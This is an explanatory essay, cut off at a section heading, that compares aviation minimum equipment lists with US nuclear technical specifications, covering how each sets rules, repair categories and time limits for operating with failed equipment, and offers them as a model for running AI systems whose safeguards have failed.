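# Minimum Equipment Lists and Nuclear Technical Specifications as Models for Running AI Systems in a Degraded State

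## Two systems of rules for operating with failed equipment

A minimum equipment list (MEL) is a document in which an airline, with its regulator's approval, sets out which equipment on an aircraft may be out of order at departure, and on what conditions. Technical specifications are the part of a US nuclear reactor's licence that sets out the equipment the reactor needs in order to run, and what its operators must do, and how quickly, when some of that equipment fails. Both provide rules in advance for whether to keep operating after a failure, so that staff don't have to work this out in the middle of a shift. A company faces the same decision when a monitor, filter or other safeguard around its AI system stops working while the system is still serving users. Aviation and nuclear power have had written rules for such decisions for more than half a century.

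### Redundancy and the single-failure criterion

Machines as complicated as an airliner or a power reactor nearly always have something wrong with them, and stopping for every fault would be ruinously expensive. Hessburg (2000), in *Minimum Equipment Lists*, cites 1994 figures from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that put the yearly cost of delays at $2.5 billion for airlines and $7.0 billion for their passengers. These figures cover delays of all kinds, not only those caused by broken equipment, but they give an idea of the pressure to depart on time.

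A delay costs money immediately and visibly, while the added risk of leaving with one item broken is small on any single flight and goes unnoticed unless something else also fails. A captain or mechanic who had to decide from scratch, with a full cabin waiting, would be weighing a certain loss against an unlikely one, and a wrong choice would usually do no harm. Engineers and regulators instead settle most of that decision in rules they write months earlier, when no flight is waiting. Hessburg notes that the pilot in command may still insist on a repair to any item the list would allow to stay broken. Regulators are open about the commercial motive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a model preamble for these lists, which gives their purpose as better use of aircraft and more convenient and economic air travel.

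Operating with a failed unit can be safe if the system has redundancy, meaning more units than the function needs, so that the remaining ones can do the job. It can also be safe if the failed equipment will not be needed. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) gives the examples of de-icing equipment on a flight that will not meet ice and a landing light on an aircraft that will not fly at night. In other cases, safety depends on a restriction. In Hessburg's example, an airliner whose cabin pressurisation has failed can still fly safely if it stays at or below 10,000 feet or carries oxygen for the people on board.

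Nuclear engineers design for redundancy using the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to do its job even if any one of its components fails. In practice a plant has two or more "trains", separate sets of pumps, valves and controls that can each do the job alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained what this means for daily operation in a letter to every power reactor licensee, *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980). Technical specifications preserve the criterion by requiring all the redundant components to work. When one does not, the plant is no longer protected against another failure, and the time allowed for repair is "a temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion".

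Suppose, for illustration, that each of two cooling trains fails to start one time in a hundred, and that the failures are independent. Both then fail together one time in ten thousand. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since one cause, such as a bad batch of valves, can disable both trains at once. With one train out for repair, the chance of having no cooling when an accident requires it rises to one in a hundred, even though the plant is running as before. This risk is tolerable only because the exposure is short, which is why nearly every permission of this kind has a time limit.

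### The default prohibition

In both fields, the law prohibits operating with failed equipment unless the operator has obtained an exception beforehand.

An aircraft is airworthy under US rules when it conforms to its type certificate, the regulator's approval of the design, and is in a condition for safe operation. The type certificate assumes that the installed equipment works, so one broken instrument is enough to make a flight illegal. The FAA lets an airline fly with a broken item that affects airworthiness only if the airline's approved MEL lists that item. Any item affecting airworthiness that is not on the list must work, which is why the list omits wings, engines and landing gear. An approved MEL is legally a change to the type design, so an aircraft with a listed item broken is still airworthy if the crew and mechanics meet every attached condition, but not if they miss one.

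European rules are similar. EASA exempts only items with no bearing on safety, such as galley equipment, films and reading lamps. The FAA handles these through a programme for non-essential equipment and furnishings (NEF) and covers missing exterior parts in a separate configuration deviation list (CDL). The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Minimum equipment for flight* forbids starting a flight with required equipment inoperative or missing unless the operator is following its MEL or has special approval to work within the wider list for the aircraft type.

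The governing text for reactors is *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) in the Code of Federal Regulations. Its central term is the limiting condition for operation (LCO), the lowest functional capability or performance of equipment that safe operation requires. When a reactor does not meet an LCO, the licensee must shut it down or follow whatever remedial action the specifications permit until the reactor meets the condition again. A typical LCO requires two working trains of emergency cooling, and a typical remedial action allows three days to repair one that fails.

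The nuclear document therefore lists what must work, while the aviation document lists what may fail, so the two treat omitted items differently. A component missing from an MEL has to work, but one missing from the technical specifications has no LCO, and the specifications set no limit on how long it may stay broken, though other controls may. Since 1995 the NRC has used four criteria to decide which equipment needs an LCO. Its definition of "operable" also covers some equipment that has no LCO of its own. In the NRC's 1980 wording, a pump is operable only if it can perform its function and the instruments, controls, power, cooling water and lubrication it depends on can perform theirs. If a burst pipe cuts off a pump's cooling water, the pump is inoperable even if it is undamaged and no LCO mentions the pipe.

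### How the rules became uniform

Both systems began as local arrangements. From the mid-1950s the FAA's predecessor let airlines fly with certain equipment inoperative, and left the lists largely to individual inspectors. According to Hessburg, two airlines flying the same model often had different lists because one airline's inspector was more cautious than the other's, and airlines complained of favouritism when they found out. By the mid-1960s the FAA had taken over the lists and was publishing one master list for each large aircraft type.

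The nuclear rule dates from December 1968. It left existing licences alone, but where a licence designated no technical specifications, the plant's whole safety analysis report counted as its specifications. For some years each plant then wrote its own. According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for its staff, these varied greatly in technical content and in how plant staff and inspectors read the requirements. In the 1970s the NRC produced standard specifications for each reactor design. In a timeline by the PWR Owners Group (2023), an industry body for pressurised water reactors, the custom specifications of 1973 required emergency core cooling only when the reactor was critical or producing power, while the standard version of 1976 also required one train during hot shutdown. The NRC produced an improved set in the 1990s and wrote the four criteria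 into the regulation in July 1995, but it did not oblige older plants to rewrite their licences to fit.

### From the master list to the airline's list

An aircraft manufacturer proposes a master minimum equipment list (MMEL) for a new aircraft type, usually while the FAA is certifying the design. A board of engineers, technical specialists and FAA inspectors develops the final version, and the FAA approves it. Each airline then writes its own MEL from the master list and sends it to the FAA office that oversees the airline, where an inspector reviews and approves it. The airline's MEL may be stricter than the MMEL but not less strict. If the airline leaves an MMEL item out of its MEL, that item must work on its aircraft.

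Airlines need an MEL because the MMEL cannot account for how a given airline flies. The UK CAA's *Minimum equipment list* guidance mentions route structure, geography, operating environment, and which airports have spare parts and mechanics. The MEL must also replace vague permissions with exact ones. For distance measuring equipment, a radio aid that gives the crew their distance from a ground station, an MMEL may refer simply to whatever the regulations require. The FAA will not accept such a phrase in an MEL. One replacement it gives as acceptable is that the equipment may be inoperative provided the flight remains below flight level 240 (roughly 24,000 feet), which a dispatcher can check against a flight plan without opening the regulations.

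Reactors have a similar pair of documents, but the two are less closely linked. The NRC publishes standard specifications for each family of plants, with blanks and bracketed values for details that vary from site to site, and encourages licensees to adopt them. Operators must follow the plant's own version, which is part of its licence.

### What a reactor's technical specifications contain

A licence applicant has to derive its specifications from the safety analysis report, the document in which it calculates how the plant would behave in a defined set of accidents. In the training manual's example, the analysis assumes that coolant pressure never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specifications set that figure as a limit. The applicant also states the reasons for its specifications, known as the bases, which are not part of the specifications themselves.

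The regulation sorts the contents into categories, and the strictest is the safety limit, a bound on an important process variable, such as pressure or temperature, that protects the physical barriers containing the radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the licensee must shut it down, with no grace period and no option to take remedial action instead. The licensee must also notify the NRC, find the cause, and wait for the NRC's permission before restarting.

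The regulation defines limiting safety system settings as the values at which protective devices act automatically. Where a variable has a safety limit, the licensee must choose the setting so that the automatic action corrects the situation before the variable reaches the limit. The margin between the setting and the limit must therefore be wide enough for the devices to detect the problem and correct it. A licensee that finds the automatic system is not functioning as required must take appropriate action, which may include a shutdown.

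The LCOs cover the equipment and starting conditions that the accident analysis relies on. The main difference between an LCO and a safety limit is that the licensee can recover from failing to meet an LCO without the NRC's permission. When a pump fails, for example, the licensee can repair it within the permitted time and keep operating, though it may have to report the event. Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show the equipment still works. The remaining main categories are design features, such as materials and geometry, that must not be altered without considering safety, and administrative controls, which deal with organisation, procedures, records and reporting.

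### An autopilot entry

EASA publishes model entries that manufacturers can use when drafting an MMEL. One of them, item 22-10-1, covers the autopilot. Its number follows an industry code in which chapter 22 is automatic flight.

| Entry | Repair category | Number installed | Number required for dispatch | Remarks or exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22-10-1A, other than commercial air transport | C | – | 0 | (M) (O) May be inoperative if deactivated and not required for the intended operation |
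| 22-10-1B, commercial air transport | C | – | 1 | (M) (O) Any beyond one may be inoperative, on the same two conditions |
| 22-10-1C, commercial air transport | B | – | 0 | (M) (O) All may be inoperative, on the same two conditions, if the operator has considered the extra crew workload and any single-pilot flight stays under visual flight rules |

The letter in the second column is the repair category. Under the FAA's definitions, a category C item needs repair within ten consecutive calendar days and a category B item within three, not counting the day the fault was recorded. The dash under "number installed" means the number varies between aircraft. The next column gives the minimum that must work, and the last gives the conditions, called provisos. (M) marks a maintenance procedure required before the aircraft flies with the item broken, here a way to ensure the dead autopilot cannot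 engage in flight. (O) marks an operating procedure, here a check on operations that need special approval, such as landing in low visibility.

Each variant is stricter in some respects and looser in others. A commercial aircraft with one working autopilot left may fly for ten days before repair. With none left, it may fly for three, with pilot fatigue taken into account. Every variant requires the faulty unit to be fully deactivated and left off, because a partly working autopilot may be more dangerous than none. EASA accepts that some designs do not allow full deactivation, and expects their manufacturers to demonstrate safeguards against erratic behaviour.

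### A core cooling entry

If a reactor loses its coolant, the emergency core cooling system pumps in borated water to keep the fuel from overheating. The 2021 revision of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants covers this system in LCO 3.5.2, which requires in one line that two trains be operable. The requirement applies in Modes 1, 2 and 3, which are power operation, startup and hot standby. A table that operators use when a train fails comes next.

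| Condition | Required Action | Completion Time |
|---|---|---|
| A. One or more trains inoperable | Restore to operable status | 72 hours, or a time from an approved risk-informed programme |
| B. Action A not completed in time | Be in Mode 3, and be in Mode 4 | 6 hours, and 12 hours |
| C. Less than the full flow of one operable train available | Enter LCO 3.0.3, the general shutdown rule | Immediately |

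If one pump fails its test, the operators enter Condition A and have 72 hours to fix it. If the pump still does not work, they enter Condition B and must have the reactor in hot standby within 6 hours and in hot shutdown, with the coolant between 200 and 350 °F, within 12. Both limits run from entry into Condition B, so the plant can spend at most 84 hours above hot shutdown after the failure, unless the risk-informed option allows longer. Read with Condition C, the phrase "one or more trains" in Condition A means that the 72 hours apply even if both trains have faults, as long as the working parts can together deliver the full flow of one good train.

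The entry attaches no proviso to those 72 hours, so the reactor may stay at full power without any change to how it runs. The autopilot entry allows more time but attaches conditions. A list of surveillance requirements follows the action table, including a check that valves are in the right position, typically every 31 days, and a test that each pump starts automatically, typically every 18 months. Aviation lists have no such section. Under EASA's definitions, a proviso that another item must be operative does not require anyone to test that item, which counts as operative unless it has been reported or is known to be faulty.

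### The take-off boundary

The largest structural difference is when the rules apply. Relief under a US MEL is available only until take-off, which the FAA defines for this purpose as the point where the pilot begins to apply power on the runway. If a fault appears during push-back or taxi, the crew, the dispatcher and the maintenance staff must agree on a repair or a deferral, complete any procedure the MEL entry requires, and amend the release if the fault changes the flight's limits, all before the flight continues. Once take-off begins, the crew handles any new failure with the flight manual and its checklists instead of the MEL, and the airline must repair or defer the fault before the next take-off.

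Europe sets the cutoff a little earlier. The UK CAA describes the MEL as listing what may be inoperative at the commencement of flight, which EASA defines as the moment the aircraft first moves under its own power to prepare for take-off. EASA asks operators to write their own guidance for faults that occur between that moment and take-off, such as those on the taxiway.

Technical specifications have no such boundary. An LCO applies whenever the reactor is in one of the modes listed in its applicability statement, and the time limit for action starts when somebody finds the fault, at any point in a run that may last many months. The rules differ because an aircraft cannot stop in midair and will land within hours anyway, when the airline has to consult the list again. A permission obtained once, at reactor startup, would have to cover far too long a period.

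Reactors do have something like a take-off check. Under the NRC's standard specifications, a plant that does not meet an LCO generally may not move into a mode where that LCO applies, unless the permitted actions would allow it to stay there indefinitely or the operators first assess the risk and find it acceptable. A plant already at power when a cooling train fails has 72 hours to repair it, but one starting up from cold shutdown cannot rely on that allowance alone to start with the train broken. A parked airliner needs nothing to keep it safe, whereas a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. In Mode 4 the specifications still require one core cooling train, and if that train fails, the operators have no repair period and must begin restoring it immediately.

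## Choosing which equipment may be out of service

Aircraft engineers consider one item at a time and work out whether the aircraft can fly safely without it. Reactor engineers work out which equipment the plant must have to keep an accident from releasing radioactivity. If engineers knew everything about their machines, both methods would identify much the same equipment as essential. In practice they overlook things, and the consequences depend on the method.

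### Equipment that nobody considered

Equipment missing from an airliner's master list has to work, unless it is part of a system that the list allows to be inoperative. If the people drawing up the list overlook a small valve outside any such system, the aircraft is grounded when the valve fails until mechanics repair it, even if the valve hardly matters. This costs the airline money, which gives it a reason to get the list corrected. As Hessburg (2001) explains in *Minimum Equipment Lists (MEL) Part 2*, an airline can petition the FAA, through the inspector who oversees it, to add an item to the master list.

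If the engineers at a reactor overlook a similar valve, it has no LCO. When it fails, the technical specifications set no deadline for repair, and the plant keeps running. Nobody loses money, so the oversight may go unnoticed until an accident or a new risk study reveals it. The definition of "operable" covers some of these cases, because a pump that depends on the valve becomes inoperable when the valve fails, but this helps only if the pump has its own LCO.

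The nuclear default is less careless than it looks next to aviation's, because requiring every unlisted part to work would force reactors to shut down for trivial faults. Every shutdown puts the plant through a transient, a disturbance in power, temperature and pressure that its equipment and operators have to handle, whereas keeping an airliner at the gate carries no comparable risk. The NRC's notice in the Federal Register (1995), announcing the rule that set the present selection criteria, lists fewer unnecessary transients among the safety benefits of shorter specifications.

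The aviation default works less well for equipment installed after the aircraft type was certified, because the master list may not include it. The FAA's *N 8900.625* (2022) gives inspectors a procedure for adding or removing relief for such items before a board has evaluated them. The FAA office that approves the airline's list makes this decision on its own, so a few local inspectors may decide what relief new equipment gets.

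### The European test for a single item

EASA expects the manufacturer to justify each item it wants on a master list, using methods EASA has agreed to. The manufacturer lists the item's functions, how they can fail, the effects of each failure and, as far as practical, the causes. If several faults can produce the same cockpit message, the manufacturer should consider every fault or combination of faults that could produce it. If an item has no effect on safety, the manufacturer only needs to show that.

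An aircraft with a broken item must still have an acceptable level of safety "as intended by the applicable requirements". It may fail to meet the exact wording of a requirement if another measure preserves the overall intent. To do this, the manufacturer can limit how the aircraft operates, transfer the function to other working equipment, or add procedures for the crew or the mechanics.

EASA's certification specification CS MMEL.140 lists four factors to weigh. EASA's model entry for the cockpit loudspeaker illustrates them, although its guidance on the speaker does not name them. The speaker may be inoperative if every crew member on duty has a working headset and a spare is within reach.

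**Lost function and safety margin.** The speaker carries warnings, messages and radio calls. EASA wants all of them to remain audible through the headsets, and the cockpit voice recorder must still be able to record them. If the recorder cannot, it also counts as inoperative, and any restrictions for an inoperative recorder apply.

**Crew workload.** The manufacturer considers whether the crew will have more to do or will do its work less well. If warnings and required calls reach the crew only through headsets, at least one crew member on duty should wear a headset at all times.

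The manufacturer assumes that the aircraft has left with the item broken, then looks for the next worst failure, meaning the further failure that would do most harm to take-off, continued flight or landing. With the speaker out, a headset could also fail, which is why there is a spare. The next worst failure may also be in another system. After a serious electrical fault, only some of the aircraft's equipment still has power, and the original safety analysis may have assumed that this includes the speakers. EASA asks manufacturers to check this, and raises a similar concern about long-range radios that run on the emergency power supply.

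Some equipment is needed only when something happens outside the aircraft. If a de-icing system is out of service, for example, flying into ice is dangerous even if nothing else on board fails. EASA therefore requires a separate assessment of the event the item was designed to protect against, where there is one.

Emergency procedures also limit which equipment may be out of service. Pilots wear masks when there is smoke in the cockpit, and the smoke procedure may require them to establish communication with each other. If it does, EASA will not permit both speakers to be out, although flight tests may support permission for one. The smoke checklist is written for an aircraft whose equipment works, and the crew has little time to find out that a step depends on a broken part. The American limit is more general. Hessburg notes that a master list may not deviate from the flight manual's limitations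 or emergency procedures, or from an airworthiness directive, which is an FAA order to correct an unsafe condition.

### When judgement is not enough

A companion provision, CS MMEL.145, sets a standard based on these factors. The manufacturer must show, at least by reasoned argument, that the broken item would not produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition when combined with either the next worst failure or the outside event. In aircraft certification, a catastrophic condition would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of those on board. A hazardous condition greatly reduces safety margins, or seriously injures or kills a few people.

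EASA will accept some items that fail this test if the manufacturer supports them with a quantitative analysis, which estimates how likely the further failures are. The probability limits for that analysis belong with the time limits, since risk grows with exposure. A quantitative analysis becomes compulsory when two things are true together:

- The item plays a part in a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, and no special operating condition, limitation or procedure reduces how severe that condition would be with the item broken.
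- Flying with the item broken leaves the aircraft one failure away from a hazardous condition, or one or two failures away from a catastrophic one.

If three separate units supply a function and losing all three would be catastrophic, an aircraft that departs with one broken is two failures away from catastrophe. One more failure would still leave a working unit, so the manufacturer might well pass the reasoned test. It must still calculate the risk unless it can find a restriction that makes losing all three less severe, such as staying out of icing conditions when the function is ice protection. EASA can accept a reasoned argument alone for conventional, simple systems on aircraft certified under less demanding rules.

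Counting failures this way assumes that everything except the listed item works. Standby equipment can fail unnoticed because it isn't used until something else fails. If one of the two remaining units in the example has already failed unnoticed, the aircraft is one failure from catastrophe and its paperwork doesn't show it. EASA treats equipment as working unless somebody has reported or knows of a fault, so a manufacturer that relies on a standby unit may need to require that the unit be checked before departure. EASA accepts extra verification tasks as one kind of maintenance procedure for keeping an item on the list.

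Mechanics may also need to know how an item failed. A pilot's push-to-talk switch that cannot transmit is a nuisance, but one stuck on can block a radio frequency for everyone else. EASA's model entry allows a spare switch to be inoperative only if mechanics have verified that it failed in the non-transmitting position or have deactivated it.

According to Hessburg, the FAA considers the failure of the next critical component within a system and whether the items allowed to be inoperative affect one another. A list of 300 items, for example, contains 44,850 possible pairs, so nobody could study each pair in the detail that EASA expects for a single item. Reviewers have to concentrate on the pairs they suspect of interacting, and an aircraft at the gate may have a combination they didn't suspect.

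### The Flight Operations Evaluation Board

A Flight Operations Evaluation Board makes these judgements for the FAA. Under *Order 8430.21B*, the manager of the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Division sets up a board for a particular aircraft and chooses its technical staff, or delegates this within the division. The division's inspectors are the FAA's specialists in how aircraft are operated and kept airworthy, and they work with the agency's certification engineers from an aircraft type's first approval until the end of its service.

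In Hessburg's 2001 account, airlines, safety organisations, foreign regulators and union representatives also help the FAA develop the master list from the manufacturer's proposal. A senior official in Washington reviews the result before the board releases it. The board keeps revising the list for as long as the aircraft type flies, perhaps meeting every year at first and every few years later.

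Manufacturers are now taking over part of this work. Under the older process, the FAA produced or updated the list itself from the manufacturer's material, which often caused delays, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Lauds New, OEM-Centric MMEL Process*. The FAA's *N 8900.707* announced an alternative in July 2024, and the version now in the FAA's standing guidance for inspectors is dated January 2026. The FAA's *Supplement to N 8900.707, New Master Minimum Equipment List Publication Process* (2026) revised the wording of the approval page in May. The FAA's *Original Equipment Manufacturer (OEM) Managed Flight Operations Evaluation Board (FOEB)*, a bulletin dated 28 August 2026, describes the current process.

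A manufacturer that chooses the new route handles the board's administration, writes new lists and updates, and publishes them on its own website. It also gains more control over when they appear. The FAA still reviews the content and approves each list by issuing a signed page that links to the manufacturer's copy, which anyone must be able to open without a password or account. If the manufacturer does not make a change the FAA wants, the FAA may revise the list and publish its own version. In the final phase, expected in 2027, manufacturers will be able to use any layout that contains the elements the FAA requires.

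By the FAA's own assessment, lists now reach airlines sooner and everyone involved has welcomed the process. But faster publication is little evidence that the agency's review is as thorough as before. The FAA still formally decides whether to grant relief, but the manufacturer now writes the text it reviews, and a reviewer working from a finished draft may find it harder to notice omissions.

### Specifications that grew too long

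The NRC had the opposite problem in the 1980s, when its technical specifications covered too much. The 1968 rule gave no clear test for what belonged in them, and from 1969 onwards licensees and the NRC added nearly every requirement that governed how a plant ran. Since a licensee cannot change its specifications without NRC approval, each addition created more paperwork, and the number of applications to amend licences rose several-fold.

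The NRC concluded that this volume was itself a hazard, because it distracted NRC staff and licensees from the most important requirements. In 1982 it proposed splitting the specifications into two tiers and requiring its prior approval for changes to the upper tier but not for most changes to the lower one. It shelved the idea, partly because it could not define the line between the tiers. In 1985, studies by an NRC task group and an industry committee both recommended explicit criteria. The NRC published three on a trial basis in 1987 and settled on four in a policy statement of July 1993. The 1995 rule gave those four the force of regulation.

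The policy statement reserves the specifications for conditions needed to prevent an abnormal event that would pose an immediate threat to public health and safety. This standard comes from a 1979 appeal ruling about the Trojan plant in Oregon.

### The four criteria

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an item that meets any one of these criteria must have an LCO.

| Criterion | What it covers | Example |
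|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installed instruments that warn the control room of serious deterioration in the coolant pressure boundary | Instruments that detect leaking coolant |
| 2 | A process variable, design feature or operating restriction that the accident analysis takes as a starting condition | Limits on coolant pressure and temperature |
| 3 | Equipment on the primary success path that acts to limit the effects of an accident | Emergency core cooling trains |
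| 4 | Equipment that is significant to public health and safety, judging by operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment | The standby liquid control system |

The coolant pressure boundary is the vessel, pipes and valves that hold the cooling water. It is one of the barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world, along with the fuel cladding and the containment building. Criteria 2 and 3 apply to accidents and transients in the plant's safety analysis that threaten one of these barriers or are assumed to involve its failure.

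The policy statement (enclosed in Grimes, 1994) also explains the scope of each criterion. Criterion 1 covers instruments that detect a leak, but not those that look for early signs of one or locate its source, such as monitors for loose parts in the coolant. Criterion 2 can cover a quantity that operators cannot read directly in the control room, as long as the analysis assumes a value for it. One example is the factor that describes how much hotter the hottest channel in the core is than the average.

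Criterion 3 depends on the phrase "primary success path". For each accident in the safety analysis, engineers work out the sequence of equipment that must operate to keep the consequences within limits, allowing for a single failure. That equipment needs an LCO, as do the systems that support and start it. Backup equipment of a different kind does not, even if it could do the same job. One example in the policy statement is the safety valves that back up the relief valves protecting a cold reactor from excess pressure. In aviation, such a backup would need its own entry in the minimum equipment list before an airline could fly with it broken.

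Only Criterion 4 can cover equipment of any kind that the designers' accident analysis overlooked. The NRC named four systems that met it from the start, including standby liquid control, which shuts down a boiling water reactor by injecting a boron solution if the control rods fail to go in. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the core, and the NRC had found that these assessments revealed weaknesses at individual plants that the standard analyses had not fully identified.

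The industry and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety complained that the agency had not explained what "significant" meant in this criterion. One commenter wanted to delete the reference to operating experience, arguing that no equipment would qualify on that ground alone. The NRC kept the wording, replying that some risk models do not capture all operating experience. It went ahead with the rule and promised to provide guidance on the threshold for "significant" later.

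A risk study showing that equipment matters is enough for the NRC to add an LCO. But if a study shows that equipment meeting one of the first three criteria hardly matters, the NRC will drop the item only if a conventional engineering review agrees. Some commenters thought this unbalanced, but it is a sensible precaution if risk models are more likely to omit a way of failing than to include one that isn't real.

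### Where the removed requirements went

A requirement that meets none of the criteria may be moved, along with its time limits and tests, from the licence to a document that the licensee controls, such as the safety analysis report. The licensee can then change the requirement without NRC approval, unless the change meets conditions in a separate regulation that make approval necessary.

Critics objected to this loss of control. Grimes's correspondent feared that plants would change operating limits without giving the public a chance to intervene, and a commenter on the 1995 rule expected enforcement to weaken. The NRC answered that the amendment moving a requirement out of the licence would be open to the public. Most later changes to that requirement, however, are not. On enforcement, the NRC wrote that it "requires" compliance with technical specifications and "expects" adherence to commitments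 in the other documents, thereby conceding that those commitments are somewhat less binding.

The same commenter asked how an agency that claimed to quantify nuclear risk could call the harm from overlong specifications "unquantifiable", and suggested that the harm might not exist. The NRC admitted that its methods had limits but said the public would still be better served if everyone concentrated on the most important items. This argument is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of people who worked with the documents rather than on any measurement of the harm.

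Older plants that choose to convert may do so very late. In September 2023, 28 years after the rule, the NRC approved new specifications for two reactors in Florida. The approval package, Mahoney's *Turkey Point Nuclear Generating Unit Nos. 3 and 4* (2023), classifies the changes as administrative, less restrictive, more restrictive or relocated. Some of the changes altered how much equipment had to work. The old specifications required three coolant loops when the reactor was in hot standby with its control rods able to move out of the core, and the new ones require two. In the hotter part of hot shutdown, the number of safety valves required on the coolant system rose from one to three.

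Other changes moved a limit to another document without altering it. The permitted band for the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core during steady operation moved to a report on core operating limits. A condition in each reactor's licence required the company to put every relocated requirement into its designated document as part of the conversion.

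## Setting how long it may stay out of service

Once engineers agree that an item may be out of service, they have to decide for how long. The added risk builds up until someone repairs the item, so the total is roughly the risk added per hour multiplied by the hours out of service. A time limit limits this total.

In the earlier example, two independent cooling trains each fail to start one time in a hundred. Suppose an accident requiring them happens once in a thousand years of operation. With both trains in service, an accident without cooling happens about once in ten million years. With one out for repair, it happens once in 100,000 years, so the outage adds a risk of almost 1 in 100,000 a year. Over 72 hours, the added risk is about 1 in 12 million, and over 30 days it is ten times as large.

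This arithmetic does not justify a limit of 72 hours over one of 50 or 100. Someone has to choose how much added risk is acceptable, and aviation and nuclear regulators have made that choice differently.

### The repair categories

EASA's *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Master Minimum Equipment List* (2020) defines four repair categories, which it calls rectification intervals.

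| Category | Longest time before repair | Start of the count |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whatever the entry states | The day after the fault is on record if the limit is in days, otherwise the moment of deferral |
| B | 3 calendar days | The day after the fault is on record |
| C | 10 calendar days | The day after the fault is on record |
| D | 120 calendar days | The day after the fault is on record |

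The day of discovery does not count, so an airline whose pilot records a category B fault at one o'clock on Monday morning has until midnight at the end of Thursday, or 95 hours, to repair it. If the pilot records it at eleven on Monday night, the deadline is the same and the airline has 73 hours. The rule is easy for mechanics to apply, but the time allowed varies with the hour the fault is recorded. EASA also expects operators to make repairs at the earliest opportunity, even when the limit allows more time.

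A limit in calendar days keeps running when the aircraft is on the ground, although the aircraft runs the added risk only when it flies. Category A entries can track exposure to that risk more closely by counting flight hours or flight days (days with at least one flight).

Equipment qualifies for Category D only if losing it does not add to the crew's workload, the crew does not rely on it routinely, and their training and habits do not depend on it. Manufacturers normally use this category for optional items that go beyond what the regulations require.

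The same piece of equipment can fall into three categories, depending on what remains available. EASA's model entries for high-frequency (HF) radio, which aircraft use for long-range communication, for example over oceans, show how this works. If an aircraft has more HF radios than its route requires, the surplus ones may be out of service for 120 days. On a route that requires two long-range systems, an aircraft with one working HF radio has ten days if satellite communication covers the whole route, including possible diversions. If the crew has only alternative procedures to fall back on, the limit is three days.

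That three-day limit belongs to category A, not category B. Airlines may be able to extend a category B limit but not a category A one. For this reason, EASA's *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Master Minimum Equipment List* (2014), the first issue of the same document, used category A for faults in electronic engine controls, the computers that regulate a turbine engine, usually with two channels that can each do the job. Flying for a limited period with certain faults in these controls is known as time-limited dispatch. A manufacturer that wanted approval for it had to show that it met CS-E 1030, a separate rule in the certification standards for engines, before the items went into category A.

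### Calculating a maximum time

Manufacturers do not calculate most time limits. EASA wants them to base the limit mainly on operational considerations, and for simple systems that need only a reasoned argument, it accepts a count of failures in place of a calculation. Such an item goes in category B or a stricter category if, once it is lost, two more independent failures or outside events would cause a catastrophe, or one more would cause a hazardous condition. Category C may be acceptable if safety margins are no smaller than with everything working.

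For an item that needs a quantitative analysis, the manufacturer starts with PF, the probability per flight hour of the catastrophic condition when the item is already broken, and FR, the item's failure rate per flight hour.

EASA's objective is a PF of no more than 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million flight hours. An item that meets it needs no calculated time limit. For a limited number of items, EASA may accept a PF between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, but the manufacturer must review these with the agency and keep the time with the item broken below a maximum:

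Maximum time in flight hours = 10⁻⁹ / (PF × FR)

A PF above 10⁻⁷ is too high for dispatch, however short the time.

The equation comes from averaging risk over the whole fleet. If an item fails FR times per flight hour and the aircraft then flies for T hours before repair, the fleet spends a fraction FR × T of its flying time with the item broken. Multiplying that fraction by PF gives the average risk these flights contribute. EASA limits this contribution to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, in line with its reliability requirement for large aeroplanes. Solving for T gives the equation.

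Suppose an item fails once in 10,000 flight hours, so FR is 10⁻⁴, and the aircraft flies at most 12 hours a day.

| PF with the item broken | Maximum flight hours | Days at 12 hours a day | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 8.3 | B |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 200 | 16.7 | C |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 500 | 41.7 | C |

The manufacturer rounds down to a standard category, so 8.3 days becomes three. It may not use such a calculation to justify a category longer than C, so 41.7 days becomes ten. Rounding down usually leaves some margin. Including the rest of the day of discovery, an aircraft could fly for at most 48 of the 100 hours with the category B item broken, and at most 132 of the 200 hours with the 200-hour item broken.

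An extension can remove that margin. If an airline could double the ten days, the aircraft might fly more than 240 hours with the 200-hour item broken. EASA therefore expects the analysis to include any extensions, and a manufacturer that wanted to allow this extension would have to put the item in category B.

The result also depends on figures that may turn out to be wrong. If the item in the first row fails three times as often as the manufacturer expected, the maximum falls from 100 hours to 33. Category B allows three days, or 36 hours of flying, which would be too long, so the item would need its own category A limit. On an aircraft type that flies only eight hours a day, the original 100 hours would last 12.5 days and justify category C.

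EASA needs the ceiling on PF because the average risk can be low even when a few flights are very dangerous. Suppose an item fails only once in ten million flight hours but leaves the aircraft with a PF of 10⁻⁵. Without the ceiling, the equation would allow 1,000 hours, or almost three months of flying, at 10,000 times the average risk that EASA aims for. Few aircraft would ever be in this state, so the fleet average would barely change, but the people on board would face the full risk. At the ceiling of 10⁻⁷, they still face 100 times the average target, though only in 1% or less of the fleet's flying time.

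There is a small gap at the other end, because an item with a PF of exactly 10⁻⁸ needs no calculation, however often it breaks. If it failed once every 1,000 flight hours and the aircraft flew 132 hours each time before repair, the fleet would exceed the 10⁻⁹ average by about a third. That excess is small for a single failure condition, but airlines would do better to replace such an unreliable item than to keep deferring its repair.

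For hazardous conditions, every probability limit is 100 times higher than for catastrophic ones. The objective is 10⁻⁶, the ceiling is 10⁻⁵, and the numerator of the equation is 10⁻⁷. If an item contributes to several catastrophic or hazardous conditions, the manufacturer calculates a time for each condition that misses its objective and uses the shortest.

Multiplying a rate by a number of hours assumes that every hour is equally risky. EASA warns that this may not hold when people have to compensate for the broken equipment. A failure with minor effects on one flight can become more serious over several flights because the extra work tires the crew. The manufacturer may need to limit the number or length of flights in addition to the calendar time.

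### Fixed Completion Times

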